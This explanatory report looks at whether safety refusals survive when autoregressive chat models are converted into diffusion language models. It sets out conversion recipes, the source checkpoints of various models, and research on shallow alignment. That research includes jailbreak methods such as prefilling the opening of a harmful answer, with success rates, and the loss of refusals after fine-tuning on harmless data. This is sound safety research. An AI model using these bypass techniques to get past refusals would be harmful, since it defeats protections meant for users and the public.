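# Whether Safety Alignment Survives Converting Autoregressive Language Models into Diffusion Language Models

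## How an autoregressive model is turned into a diffusion model

A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or random words and refines many positions at once, over several passes, until the text is readable. The chatbots most people know are autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right, with each new token depending on those before it. Since about 2024, developers have been cheaply turning autoregressive models into diffusion models. They take the weights of a finished autoregressive model, the billions of numbers set by its training, and continue training them with a different objective until the model generates by diffusion. This retraining is called conversion, the original model is the source model, and the result is the converted model.

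Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse before they release it, so source models often have this training already. Whoever converts such a model may expect it to keep refusing, but whether it does depends on what the conversion changes in the model.

### Next-token prediction and denoising

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying many small predictions. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, the report on a converted model from the University of Hong Kong and Huawei, set this out for a text **x** of N tokens. Written in full, the product is

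$$p_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = p_\theta(\mathbf{x}^1)\times p_\theta(\mathbf{x}^2 \mid \mathbf{x}^1)\times\cdots\times p_\theta(\mathbf{x}^N \mid \mathbf{x}^1,\dots,\mathbf{x}^{N-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights. For "the cat sat", the product is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". Training adjusts the weights so that real texts get high probability, and every token in the training data supplies one prediction to learn from. The network behind nearly all these models, the transformer, has attention layers in which each position draws information from others. A causal mask in those layers hides all later positions, since the model could otherwise read off the token it has to predict.

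Generation follows the same order, which has two drawbacks. Writing n tokens takes n sequential runs of the network. The model also never revises a token it has written, so an early mistake carries through the rest of the output, as Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) note in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*.

Masked diffusion, the most common kind of text diffusion, trains the network on a different exercise. The training program takes a clean text, draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token, with probability t, by a special marker that means "blank". The network then has to predict the original tokens from whatever is still visible on either side. The loss that Ye and colleagues give for this, with m for the blank marker, is

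$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}_0,\,t,\,\mathbf{x}_t}\; w(t)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathbf{x}_t^n = m]\,\log p_\theta(\mathbf{x}_0^n \mid \mathbf{x}_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_0$ is the clean text and $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the same text after masking at rate t. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so only masked tokens contribute to the loss. The loss at each masked position is larger when the model gave the true token a lower probability. The expectation averages over texts, masking rates and random choices of which tokens to mask. The weight w(t) corrects for the masking rate and is usually 1/t. In a text of 100 tokens, a rate of 0.1 masks about ten tokens, each weighted by 10, while a rate of 0.5 masks about fifty, each weighted by 2. (The Dream paper gives the range of w(t) as 0 to 1, but 1/t is never below 1.) Dream's developers then adjusted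 the weight for each token, so that a masked token with many visible neighbours counts more than one in the middle of a long gap.

The autoregressive and diffusion training objectives are similar. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares them with everything else held constant. In that comparison, both use the same kind of per-token loss, but they differ in which positions the attention layers can see and which token the network has to predict. The similarity makes it possible to convert an autoregressive model into a diffusion model.

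To answer a prompt, a masked diffusion model keeps the prompt fixed and appends blanks, called the canvas. In each denoising step, the network predicts all the blanks. A sampler then keeps some of the predictions, commonly the most probable ones, and leaves the other positions blank. The steps repeat until the canvas is full. Tokens kept in the same step are predicted independently of each other, so they can clash; Kuleshov and colleagues give "she sell" as an example.

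The models mostly fill the canvas from left to right, although the procedure doesn't require any order. *dQwen3.5* (Xue, Rout and colleagues, 2026) measures the order on a scale where 0.5 is random and 1 is strictly left to right. Over all pairs of positions, the diffusion models tested scored roughly 0.88 to 0.97, including LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch as a diffusion model. The order between neighbouring positions was much looser, at 0.58 to 0.66.

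### Masks, random tokens and blocks

Plain masked diffusion, like autoregressive generation, does not change a token once it has been generated. Training only replaces tokens with blanks, so the network is never trained to replace a wrong word with a better one. Samplers can get around this by blanking out some finished tokens again, which Kuleshov and colleagues call remasking.

Uniform-noise diffusion (also "uniform-state") removes the limitation at its root. It has no blank marker. The corruption step replaces tokens by other tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, and the network has to recover the original. In Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the noise acts on each position i separately, and the probability of finding token v there at time t is

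$$P(x_t^i = v) = \begin{cases}\kappa_t + \dfrac{1-\kappa_t}{V} & \text{if } v \text{ is the original token}\\[1ex] \dfrac{1-\kappa_t}{V} & \text{for every other token}\end{cases}$$

At each position i, the original token stays with probability $\kappa_t$, and otherwise a token drawn at random from the V tokens of the vocabulary replaces it. The draw can return the original token, which is why the first line has an extra term. As t goes from 0 to 1, $\kappa_t$ falls from 1 to 0 and the text gradually becomes random noise. Since any token in the canvas might be noise, the model can revise any of them at any step. DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts the tokens the model is least uncertain about and re-randomises the rest, and a token accepted in one step may still change in the next.

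If a model's first few steps produce an opening such as "I'm sorry, but" or "Sure, here is", later steps can overwrite it under uniform noise but not under plain masking.

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists self-correction and good results in few steps as advantages of uniform noise, and worse perplexity as its drawback, meaning that the model predicts held-out text less well. Most conversions use masks. DiffusionGemma is the large exception and uses uniform noise, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unifusion*, used it on a small scale with GPT-2.

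Many recent models also generate block by block. The model denoises a block of, for example, 32 tokens, freezes it, and starts on the next block with the finished text as context. Tokens within a block can appear in any order, but the blocks are generated from left to right. Freezing lets the program store and reuse its computations for the finished text, which saves a great deal of computation, and lets an answer have any length. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens and can revise only the tokens in the current block. An autoregressive model can be seen as a block diffusion model with one-token blocks, and *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) bases its conversion method on this idea.

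### The steps of a conversion

Conversion begins by copying every weight of the source model into a new model with the same architecture. Dream 7B, for example, has the configuration of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model from Alibaba. A masked model also needs a vocabulary entry for the blank, and Xue and colleagues reassigned one that the source model no longer needed.

Next, the developers make the attention layers bidirectional. In an ordinary transformer this means switching off the causal mask, which takes almost no code but badly disrupts the model. When Ye and colleagues converted a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model as a trial, the switch made the loss start high, but over 200 billion tokens it stayed below the loss of a model trained from scratch. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) warns that changing the objective directly often makes training unstable and severely degrades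 what the source model had learned.

Developers therefore often make the change gradually. *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models* (2024), an early and influential recipe, gradually loosens the causal mask in its small GPT-2 conversions, but switches its larger model, DiffuLLaMA, to two-way attention at once. Bie and colleagues instead increase the block size from one token to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, which makes the whole training sequence a single block, and then return to a small block for speed. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* repeatedly doubles the block size until it reaches 32, and uses a next-token loss alongside the denoising loss to keep the model close to the source model's behaviour.

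These choices can greatly affect how much of the source model's ability survives conversion. In a controlled comparison, *Efficient-DLM* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2025) converted the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways, each time on 50 billion tokens, and averaged its accuracy over six coding and mathematics benchmarks. The source model scored 41.8. The converted model scored 19.3 with attention open across the whole text, and 38.4 with attention open only inside blocks of 16 tokens and clean text before each block. The weights also moved further from their starting values under fully open attention. The drop in accuracy can be smaller, however. Dream 7B, a larger model converted with more than ten times as many tokens, used full two-way attention and scored 69.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 71.9 for its source.

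The third step determines which position each prediction is read from. At each position, a transformer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and derives a prediction from it. In an autoregressive model, hidden state i predicts token i+1, so in "the quick brown fox" the state at "quick" predicts "brown". A diffusion model trained from scratch would predict a blank token from the state at the blank itself. Dream keeps the autoregressive arrangement, so if "brown" is blank, the state at "quick" still predicts it. This is called the shift operation, and Dream uses it because the source model learned from trillions of tokens to put next-token information in that state. The first word of an answer therefore comes from the last position of the prompt, as it did in the source model.

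The shift is common but not necessary. Fu and colleagues found that dropping it raised the average score slightly, from 18.1 to 19.3 with fully open attention and from 37.7 to 38.4 with blocks. They suspect that, with the shift, the hidden state at a blank has to both work out its own missing token and predict the next one. *SDAR* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2025) also omits the shift.

The model is then trained further on the denoising loss, which takes most of the computing. Dream was trained on 580 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code, all from open datasets. Ye and colleagues found that the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was critical. When it was too high, the left-to-right knowledge in the copied weights degraded rapidly, and when it was too low, the model struggled to learn denoising. More training does not always help. When Xue and colleagues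 increased training from 50 to 100 billion tokens, their smallest model improved on five of seven benchmarks, but their largest improved on only one.

After this stage, the converted model can complete documents but does not reliably follow instructions, at least if the source model could not. The last step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training on example prompts with the desired responses. The loss is the same, except that noise is applied only to the response. This matches how the model is used, with a complete prompt and an empty space for the answer. Dream's developers trained on 1.8 million prompt-response pairs, going through the data three times, and called this lightweight. Bie and colleagues added preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

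### Why developers convert

Developers convert existing models mainly because conversion takes much less training than starting from scratch. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that LLaDA was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. Dream, converted from Qwen2.5, used about 0.6 trillion and still scored higher on mathematics (77.2 against 70.9 on the GSM8K word problems) and far higher on code (57.9 against 32.9 on HumanEval). This comparison somewhat favors conversion, because Qwen2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens, but a laboratory that downloads Qwen2.5 for free pays only for the conversion. Xue and colleagues list seven conversions that used between 65 billion tokens (DiffuLLaMA) and 580 billion (Dream), against roughly 2 to 12 trillion for training from scratch. The 12 trillion figure is for LLaDA's successor, iLLaDA, which Nie, Min and colleagues (2026)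 describe in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*.

Denoising is also a slow way to learn a language. Cheng and colleagues trained autoregressive and masked diffusion models with the same architecture, data and budget, and the autoregressive models performed better. They attribute this partly to masking, because visible tokens serve only as context and much of the computation in each pass does not directly train the model. According to Kuleshov and colleagues, some studies estimate that diffusion needs sixteen times as much compute, although later work has narrowed the gap. It therefore makes sense to train a model autoregressively first and change how it generates text afterwards.

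Developers gain generation speed from the conversion. DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per run of the network and about 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its conversion used less than a tenth as many tokens as the source model's original training.

The original 8-billion-parameter LLaDA and iLLaDA were trained from scratch, but the 16- and 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.0 models were converted from autoregressive models. Kuleshov and colleagues mistakenly list LLaDA models up to 100 billion parameters as trained from scratch in a table of model families. Only models that were trained from scratch can serve as a comparison for studying what a converted model inherited.

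### Refusals and the denoising objective

A base checkpoint, the version of a language model saved after pretraining only, continues whatever text it gets and seldom refuses (declines) a request. Developers turn it into a post-trained checkpoint with instruction tuning and, usually, safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful content. The simplest form of safety training is more SFT, on examples that pair a harmful prompt with a polite refusal. A reinforcement learning stage often follows, which rewards the model for acceptable answers.

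Researchers test the converted model with direct requests and jailbreaks. A direct request is a plainly stated harmful question, such as how to build a bomb. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse, perhaps by wrapping the question in a story or by writing the first words of a compliant answer for the model. A model may refuse direct requests but answer simple jailbreaks, so a claim that safety training survived a conversion needs to specify the kind of request.

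Safety training adjusts a model's existing weights rather than adding a separate refusal module. It changes the probabilities of certain tokens after certain prompts, so that "I can't help with that" becomes likely where a set of instructions used to be. Conversion copies these weights and then retrains them. The denoising loss adds up penalties for the model's predictions of masked tokens in whatever text the developers supply, and it treats the words of a refusal like any others. If that text is web pages, mathematics and code, hardly any of it rewards the model for declining a harmful request or directly punishes it for doing so. The danger is that training on hundreds of billions of tokens of unrelated text could weaken refusals as a side effect, because it changes the same weights.

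There is some reason to expect a converted model to inherit properties of its source model. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Retrain—Align* that conversion has to relearn the path by which a model produces text but can leave its representations of language largely unchanged. They added a loss term that kept the converted model's hidden states close to the source model's at every layer. With this term, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 40.5 per cent of a set of coding problems within ten attempts, against 31.1 per cent without it. The gain shows that the source model's internal states are worth keeping and that an ordinary conversion, which has no such term, lets some of them drift.

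Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the internal computation of two 7-billion-parameter autoregressive models with that of their diffusion conversions. On tasks that depend mainly on the preceding text, the converted models largely kept the inherited pathways. On tasks where an answer has to satisfy constraints across its whole length, the computation reorganised much more and moved towards earlier layers. A refusal depends mostly on the prompt, so it would seem to belong with the first group, but that is a guess by analogy.

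Refusals appear nowhere in the denoising objective. What, then, keeps them in a converted model?

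## Which converted models started from a safety-trained checkpoint

Many conversions, including several of the best known, copied the weights of a base checkpoint that had not been trained to refuse. Anyone judging whether safety alignment survived a conversion therefore has to find out first which checkpoint the model started from.

Strictly, "base model" means a checkpoint with no post-training, but writers on conversion also use it loosely for whatever model a project started from, so the term alone doesn't show whether that model was safety-trained. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls Gemma 4 the base model, although DiffusionGemma started from Gemma 4's final post-trained weights. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) says that Fast-dLLM v2, a block diffusion model, has the same base model as Dream, just after noting that Fast-dLLM v2 came from the instruction-tuned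 version.

Checkpoint names help identify the starting model, but naming conventions change between releases. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, Qwen2.5-7B is the base checkpoint and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the post-trained one. In the Qwen3 series, Qwen3-8B is the post-trained checkpoint and Qwen3-8B-Base is the base. Cheng and colleagues, who built the SDAR model, write that they started from the Qwen3 base models. Their account should take precedence over *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which gives Qwen3-8B as the source and so, read literally, implies that SDAR came from a chat model.

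The table gives the lineage of each model.

| Model | Source model | Source checkpoint | Tokens used in conversion | Later instruction or preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuLLaMA 7B | Llama 2 7B | base | 65 billion | none |
| Dream 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | base | 580 billion | SFT on 1.8 million pairs |
| SDAR, 1.7B to 30B | Qwen3 base models | base | 50 billion | SFT on 4 billion tokens |
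| LLaDA2.0, 16B and 100B | Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0 | base | probably over 100 billion | SFT, then preference training on 1.5 million pairs |
| Fast-dLLM v2, 1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Instruct | post-trained | about 1 billion | none separate (the conversion itself used instruction data) |
| FLUID 7B | openPangu-Embedded-7B | post-trained, by inference | at most 2.6 billion | none separate (the conversion itself used instruction data) |
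| DiffusionGemma 26B | Gemma 4 26B A4B | post-trained | under 10% of the source's training tokens, including the later stage | reinforcement learning combined with sampler distillation |
| LLaDA 8B | none (trained from scratch) | none | none (2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining) | SFT on 4.5 million pairs |

Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion (2026) is missing because its source checkpoint is unconfirmed. Until that is settled, its refusals are not evidence for or against inheritance.

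### Conversions of base checkpoints

Dream started from a base Qwen checkpoint and DiffuLLaMA from a base Llama checkpoint, so neither began as a safety-tuned chatbot.

DiffuLLaMA started from a checkpoint without safety training. Meta released Llama 2 in a pretrained version and a chat version, and only the chat version had safety training. According to *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, the developers took the pretrained 7-billion-parameter version and continued its pretraining on SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text, and on StarCoder's programming code. They left instruction tuning to future work, so DiffuLLaMA had no safety training after its conversion either.

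Dream almost certainly started from a base checkpoint, although Ye and colleagues name the source only as "Qwen2.5 7B". The name without a suffix refers to the base checkpoint. Their table of base models compares Dream, before its instruction tuning, with a Qwen2.5 7B that scores 71.9 on MMLU. A separate table compares Dream-Instruct with the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B, which scores 76.6. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* traces both Dream and Fast-dLLM v2 to Qwen2.5-7B but adds "here its instruction-tuned version" only for Fast-dLLM v2.

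Dream-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct share a pretrained ancestor but were post-trained separately, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of conversion. Alibaba used about a million pairs for SFT and 150,000 more for reinforcement learning, according to Ye and colleagues, while Dream's developers used 1.8 million pairs for SFT and no reinforcement learning. If Dream-Instruct refuses fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the difference in post-training could explain the entire gap. The gap would not show that conversion had destroyed Qwen's safety training, because Dream's weights never had it.

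Cheng and colleagues also started SDAR from base checkpoints, but they built a better comparison by training each Qwen3 source model in two ways. They converted one copy to block diffusion on 50 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on 4 billion tokens of instruction data. They trained the other copy on the same data but kept the ordinary next-token objective, so the two versions differ only in how they learn and generate. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about format and length, the SDAR models scored 0.1 points above their autoregressive counterparts at 1.7 billion parameters, 1.8 below at 4 billion, 0.6 above at 8 billion and 2.9 above at 30 billion. The denoising objective therefore seems to teach instruction-following about as well as next-token training does. The same may be true of refusal, but IFEval doesn't test it because it contains no harmful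 requests.

LLaDA2.0 was probably converted from pretrained models that had not yet been tuned for chat, though the paper's wording is ambiguous. Bie and colleagues write that they began with "the AR base models Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0" (AR means autoregressive), but their benchmark tables also use the name Ling-mini-2.0 for the finished chat model. The strict sense of "base" fits better because they describe their own post-training as turning the model "from a raw predictive engine into a capable and efficient assistant". The token figure in the table is also an inference. A footnote reports that one training trick helped during conversion only on corpora under 100 billion tokens, so they reserved it for post-training, which implies that the conversion corpus was larger than that.

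LLaDA2.0 had the fullest post-training of the models converted from base checkpoints. It included Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two answers by a wider margin than a frozen copy of itself does. DPO can teach refusal if the pairs rank a refusal above a harmful answer. Bie and colleagues write that they optimised the released models for safety, but the data they describe do not make clear how. Their SFT data cover reasoning, general and industrial tasks, and they list the 1.5 million preference pairs as covering general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, among other domains. None of their 47 benchmarks measures harmful content. The "Agent & Alignment" category tests tool use and instruction following.

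### Conversions of post-trained checkpoints

Three conversions in the table started from a model that already answered as an assistant, so these source models may have had trained refusals that conversion could remove. Only testing each source model can show how often it refused before conversion.

*Fast-dLLM v2* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with little training. The 7-billion-parameter model took 2,500 steps, about 12 hours on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Dream's conversion used 580 times as many tokens. Fast-dLLM v2 also changed attention less, letting tokens attend to later ones only within the same block of 32. Both the short training and the limited change to attention should help preserve what the source models had learned, because the weights had fewer steps in which to change and needed to change less.

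Their training data make the inheritance harder to read. Wu and colleagues used Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset, which consists mostly of mathematics and code but has a small safety category, about one example in a thousand. A refusal in Fast-dLLM v2 could therefore come from Qwen's safety training or, less probably, from those examples. Wu and colleagues also trained a control that helps here. They fine-tuned the original Qwen models on the same data for the same number of steps, with the ordinary next-token objective. If R is the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests, the total loss splits into two parts:

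$$R_{\text{source}} - R_{\text{converted}} = (R_{\text{source}} - R_{\text{control}}) + (R_{\text{control}} - R_{\text{converted}})$$

The difference between the source and the control is the effect of further fine-tuning on this dataset, which might weaken or strengthen refusals in any model. The difference between the control and the converted model is the effect of switching to diffusion. Wu and colleagues measured both effects on ability but not on refusals. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter source scored 46.8, the control 43.5 and the converted model 38.1. Of the 8.7 points lost, 3.3 came from the data and 5.4 from diffusion. On IFEval the scores were 41.2, 39.4 and 47.0, so the data lowered the score slightly and diffusion raised it by more. Comparing only the source with the converted model would not separate the two effects.

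DiffusionGemma is the largest conversion of a post-trained checkpoint in the table. Google DeepMind's developers say they used "the final post-trained, publicly released weights" of Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion for any one token. The conversion was heavier than Fast-dLLM v2's. It used "fewer than 10%" of the source's training tokens, but that may still be a very large number. The developers do not give the total for Gemma 4, but a tenth of Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens would be 1.8 trillion, three times what Dream used.

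The conversion also had a second stage, which combined reinforcement learning with training the model to finish in fewer denoising steps. The developers adapted the data for this stage from Gemma 4's own reinforcement learning. They name helpfulness, mathematical reasoning, coding and instruction-following among its targets, but not refusal or safety. The adapted data could still include prompts where the model was rewarded for refusing, in which case the second stage would have given it further training in refusal as well as preserving the refusals it inherited. A comparison of DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 therefore tests the whole conversion pipeline, including the second stage.

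*From AR to Diffusion* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) converts openPangu-Embedded-7B into a model called FLUID. The training data consists of prompts from several public instruction datasets and the source model's answers to them. The source model was almost certainly instruction-tuned, since it could write usable answers to several million instructions, and its label in the table is based on this inference. The conversion kept strict left-to-right attention and used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

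This method copies the source model's behaviour through the training data as well as the weights. If a prompt in the public datasets asked for something harmful and the source model refused, the refusal became a training example, and FLUID learned it again under the new objective. How often this happened depends on how many harmful prompts the datasets contained. Anyone who wanted refusals to survive conversion could use the same method and add harmful prompts to the datasets.

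### Dream's instruction data

Dream inherited no safety training, so any trained refusals in Dream-Instruct most likely come from its instruction data. Ye and colleagues assembled the 1.8 million pairs from two public collections. One is from Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's open data and recipes for post-training. The other is the instruction data Hugging Face published for SmolLM 2, its family of small language models.

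Tulu 3's published SFT mixture has about 939,000 examples, of which about 111,000 (12 per cent) come from three datasets on safety and non-compliance. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 each, and CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model should decline for various reasons, supplies about 11,000. The SmolLM 2 mixture has roughly a million examples of conversation, rewriting, summarising, mathematics and code, but no safety category.

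Ye and colleagues do not break down what they kept. The two mixtures together hold about two million examples, so the team must have left some out. If they kept all the Tulu 3 safety sets, these made up about 6 per cent of Dream's instruction data. Nothing in their description suggests that they filtered the safety sets out, but if they did, the figure could be close to zero.

There are fewer refusals than safety examples because WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers to prevent over-refusal. Tulu 3's ordinary chat data add some refusals, since they include 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4, which declined some requests. An exact count would require the filtered dataset, but tens of thousands of refusals is a reasonable estimate if filtering did not remove the safety sets.

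That would be more than enough for Dream-Instruct to learn to refuse from scratch. The method is "lightweight", but that does not mean the model had no safety training.

### Where a converted model's refusals can come from

A refusal in a converted model has three possible origins. The model may have inherited it from the source model's post-training, if conversion did not change the weights enough to erase it. Developers may have taught it again during or after conversion, using instruction data that contains refusals. Or the model may have learned it incidentally from pretraining text.

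Pretraining text is the least obvious of these possibilities. Web pages contain forum moderators turning down requests, help desks explaining what they cannot do, and, in recent years, many copied chatbot conversations. Some developers also pretrain on text that other models wrote. Cheng and colleagues mention that the last stage of Qwen3's pretraining used 6 trillion tokens of synthetic data. A base checkpoint trained on enough of this text may decline a harmful request because refusals commonly follow such prompts. Conversion on general text could weaken or reinforce that tendency, depending on what the text contains.

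What a developer can expect from the next conversion depends on where the refusals in existing converted models came from. If they survived from the source model's post-training, a developer who converts a chat model that refuses harmful requests can hope that its refusals will survive too. If Dream-Instruct refuses because it was trained on the Tulu 3 data, its refusals show only that a diffusion model can learn from safety examples, and a developer who leaves out those examples should not expect the converted model to refuse.

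DiffuLLaMA isolates the effect of pretraining text most cleanly because it had no post-training, so any refusals it produces were learned from general text. It is hard to test, however, because it was never taught to answer questions, and a model that only continues a prompt may fail to give harmful instructions without refusing to. Dream-Base, which Ye and colleagues released alongside Dream-Instruct, has the same advantage and drawback. It should be compared with Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was converted from.

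Dream-Instruct, SDAR and LLaDA2.0 are useful for studying re-teaching. The difference in refusals between Dream-Base and Dream-Instruct measures what the 1.8 million pairs added, provided the evaluator can tell a refusal from a failure to understand the request. Comparing SDAR with its autoregressive twins shows whether the same instruction data teach refusal equally well under the autoregressive and diffusion objectives. Neither comparison can show whether safety training survives conversion, because the source models had none.

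LLaDA 8B was not converted from another model, so any refusals must come from its 4.5 million instruction pairs or its pretraining text. Comparing it with Dream-Instruct, which was converted, would not isolate the effect of conversion, because the two models also differ in pretraining data, instruction data and size. Cheng and colleagues ran a much better controlled comparison. They pretrained two 2-billion-parameter models, one autoregressive and one masked diffusion, then continued training each with its original method and also converted each to block diffusion. They fine-tuned all four resulting models on the same instruction data. A refusal test on those four models would show whether starting from an autoregressive model affects refusals when everything else is equal, but the published tests cover only reasoning, mathematics and code.

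Only conversions of post-trained checkpoints can test whether safety training is inherited, and each of the three has a complication. FLUID learned from its source's answers, and DiffusionGemma had a further round of reinforcement learning on data adapted from its source's recipe. Fast-dLLM v2 is the best test of the three because it has the shortest conversion, a small share of safety data and a matched control. But its result would apply to a conversion of about a billion tokens with bidirectional attention only inside short blocks, so it could not show that refusals would survive a conversion like Dream's.

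The most informative experiment would convert the base and post-trained checkpoints of one model with the same recipe and data, then compare the refusals of the two converted models. Any extra refusals in the model converted from the post-trained checkpoint would have to come from that checkpoint's post-training. None of the lineages in the table includes such a pair, although Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are both public and Fast-dLLM v2's recipe takes little enough compute to run on each.

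## Where refusals can be lost during conversion

A post-trained checkpoint can lose refusals at four stages of conversion. Developers change its attention pattern, may train it at length on general text, fine-tune it on instructions, and sometimes finish with reinforcement learning. None of the conversion papers described so far reports refusal rates between these stages, so the best guide is research on ordinary autoregressive chat models. In those models, refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response, and a small amount of training on harmless data can remove most refusals.

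### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call alignment shallow when safety training mainly changes a model's probabilities for the first few tokens of its response. They compared the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful. The chat version of Llama 2 opened 96.1 per cent of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma opened 96.7 per cent with "I am unable".

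To see where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each instruction. They fed these answers to the chat model and the base model and measured, at each position k, how far the two disagreed about the next token:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

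Here x is the instruction, $y_{<k}$ is the harmful answer up to position k, and each π is a model's probability distribution over the next token. This KL divergence is zero where the two models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions differ more. In both families it was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

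An attacker can exploit this by writing the start of the model's answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0 per cent when given the first forty. The rate was close to zero when it was given none.

Qi and colleagues also made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their responses with a refusal. Llama 2's harmful-response rate fell from 68.6 per cent to 14.4 per cent with "I apologize" and to 2.1 per cent with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma's fell from 85.4 per cent to 1.0 per cent with the longer phrase. These models had already learned in pretraining that text which opens with a refusal seldom goes on to give the requested instructions, so safety training can get most of its effect by making a few opening words likely.

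The usual training methods do little to teach a model more than that. People who write example responses don't start a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning that could be penalized.

Post-training therefore contributes a small part of a refusal, mostly the link from a harmful prompt to an opening phrase. Conversion could break that link and leave the rest of the model working.

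### Losses from harmless fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model on their own harmless data with the ordinary next-token objective. The refusals lost this way show what to expect from retraining without a switch to diffusion. In the earlier decomposition for Fast-dLLM v2, the effect of retraining alone is the difference between the source and the control.

Qi and colleagues tried three narrow tasks. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. Both teams tested on HEx-PHI. The table gives harmful-response rates in per cent.

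| Chat model | Harmless data | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Samsum (dialogue summaries) | 1.5 | 23.4 | | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SQL Create Context (database queries) | 1.5 | 15.4 | | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.5 | 3.3 | | Qi and colleagues |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | the same three datasets | 1.8 | 2.0 to 2.9 | | Qi and colleagues |
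| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | Guo and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 6.2 | 71.2 | 44.8 | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5,000 Alpaca examples | 7.3 | 57.9 | 9.1 | Guo and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 Dolly examples | 7.3 | 73.6 | | Guo and colleagues |

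The losses range from almost nothing to most of the model's refusals. The type of data probably explains part of this variation, since Alpaca and Dolly pair every kind of request with a direct answer, while a summarisation dataset trains one narrow skill. It can't explain all of it, because mathematics problems barely affected Llama 2 and Gemma in the table, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on the same GSM8K problems, though less than after training on harmful data.

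How aggressively the model is trained also matters. Guo and colleagues made only 25 weight updates in their 100-example runs, going through the examples five times in batches of 20. Their 5,000-example runs damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 28.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, so these runs are a poor model of a careful conversion. The 100-example run on Qwen is more worrying because the harmful-response rate rose by 56 points while MMLU fell by less than 5, so a developer who checked only ability benchmarks would have noticed little.

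Two precautions did not prevent the collapse. Guo and colleagues first trained some models on an extra 10,000 safety examples, which brought their harmful-response rate to zero, but 100 Alpaca examples still raised it to 59.6 per cent for Llama and 67.5 per cent for Qwen. They also tried choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose training signal least resembled that of harmful data, but Llama's rate still rose to between 52.7 and 66.7 per cent, depending on the selection method.

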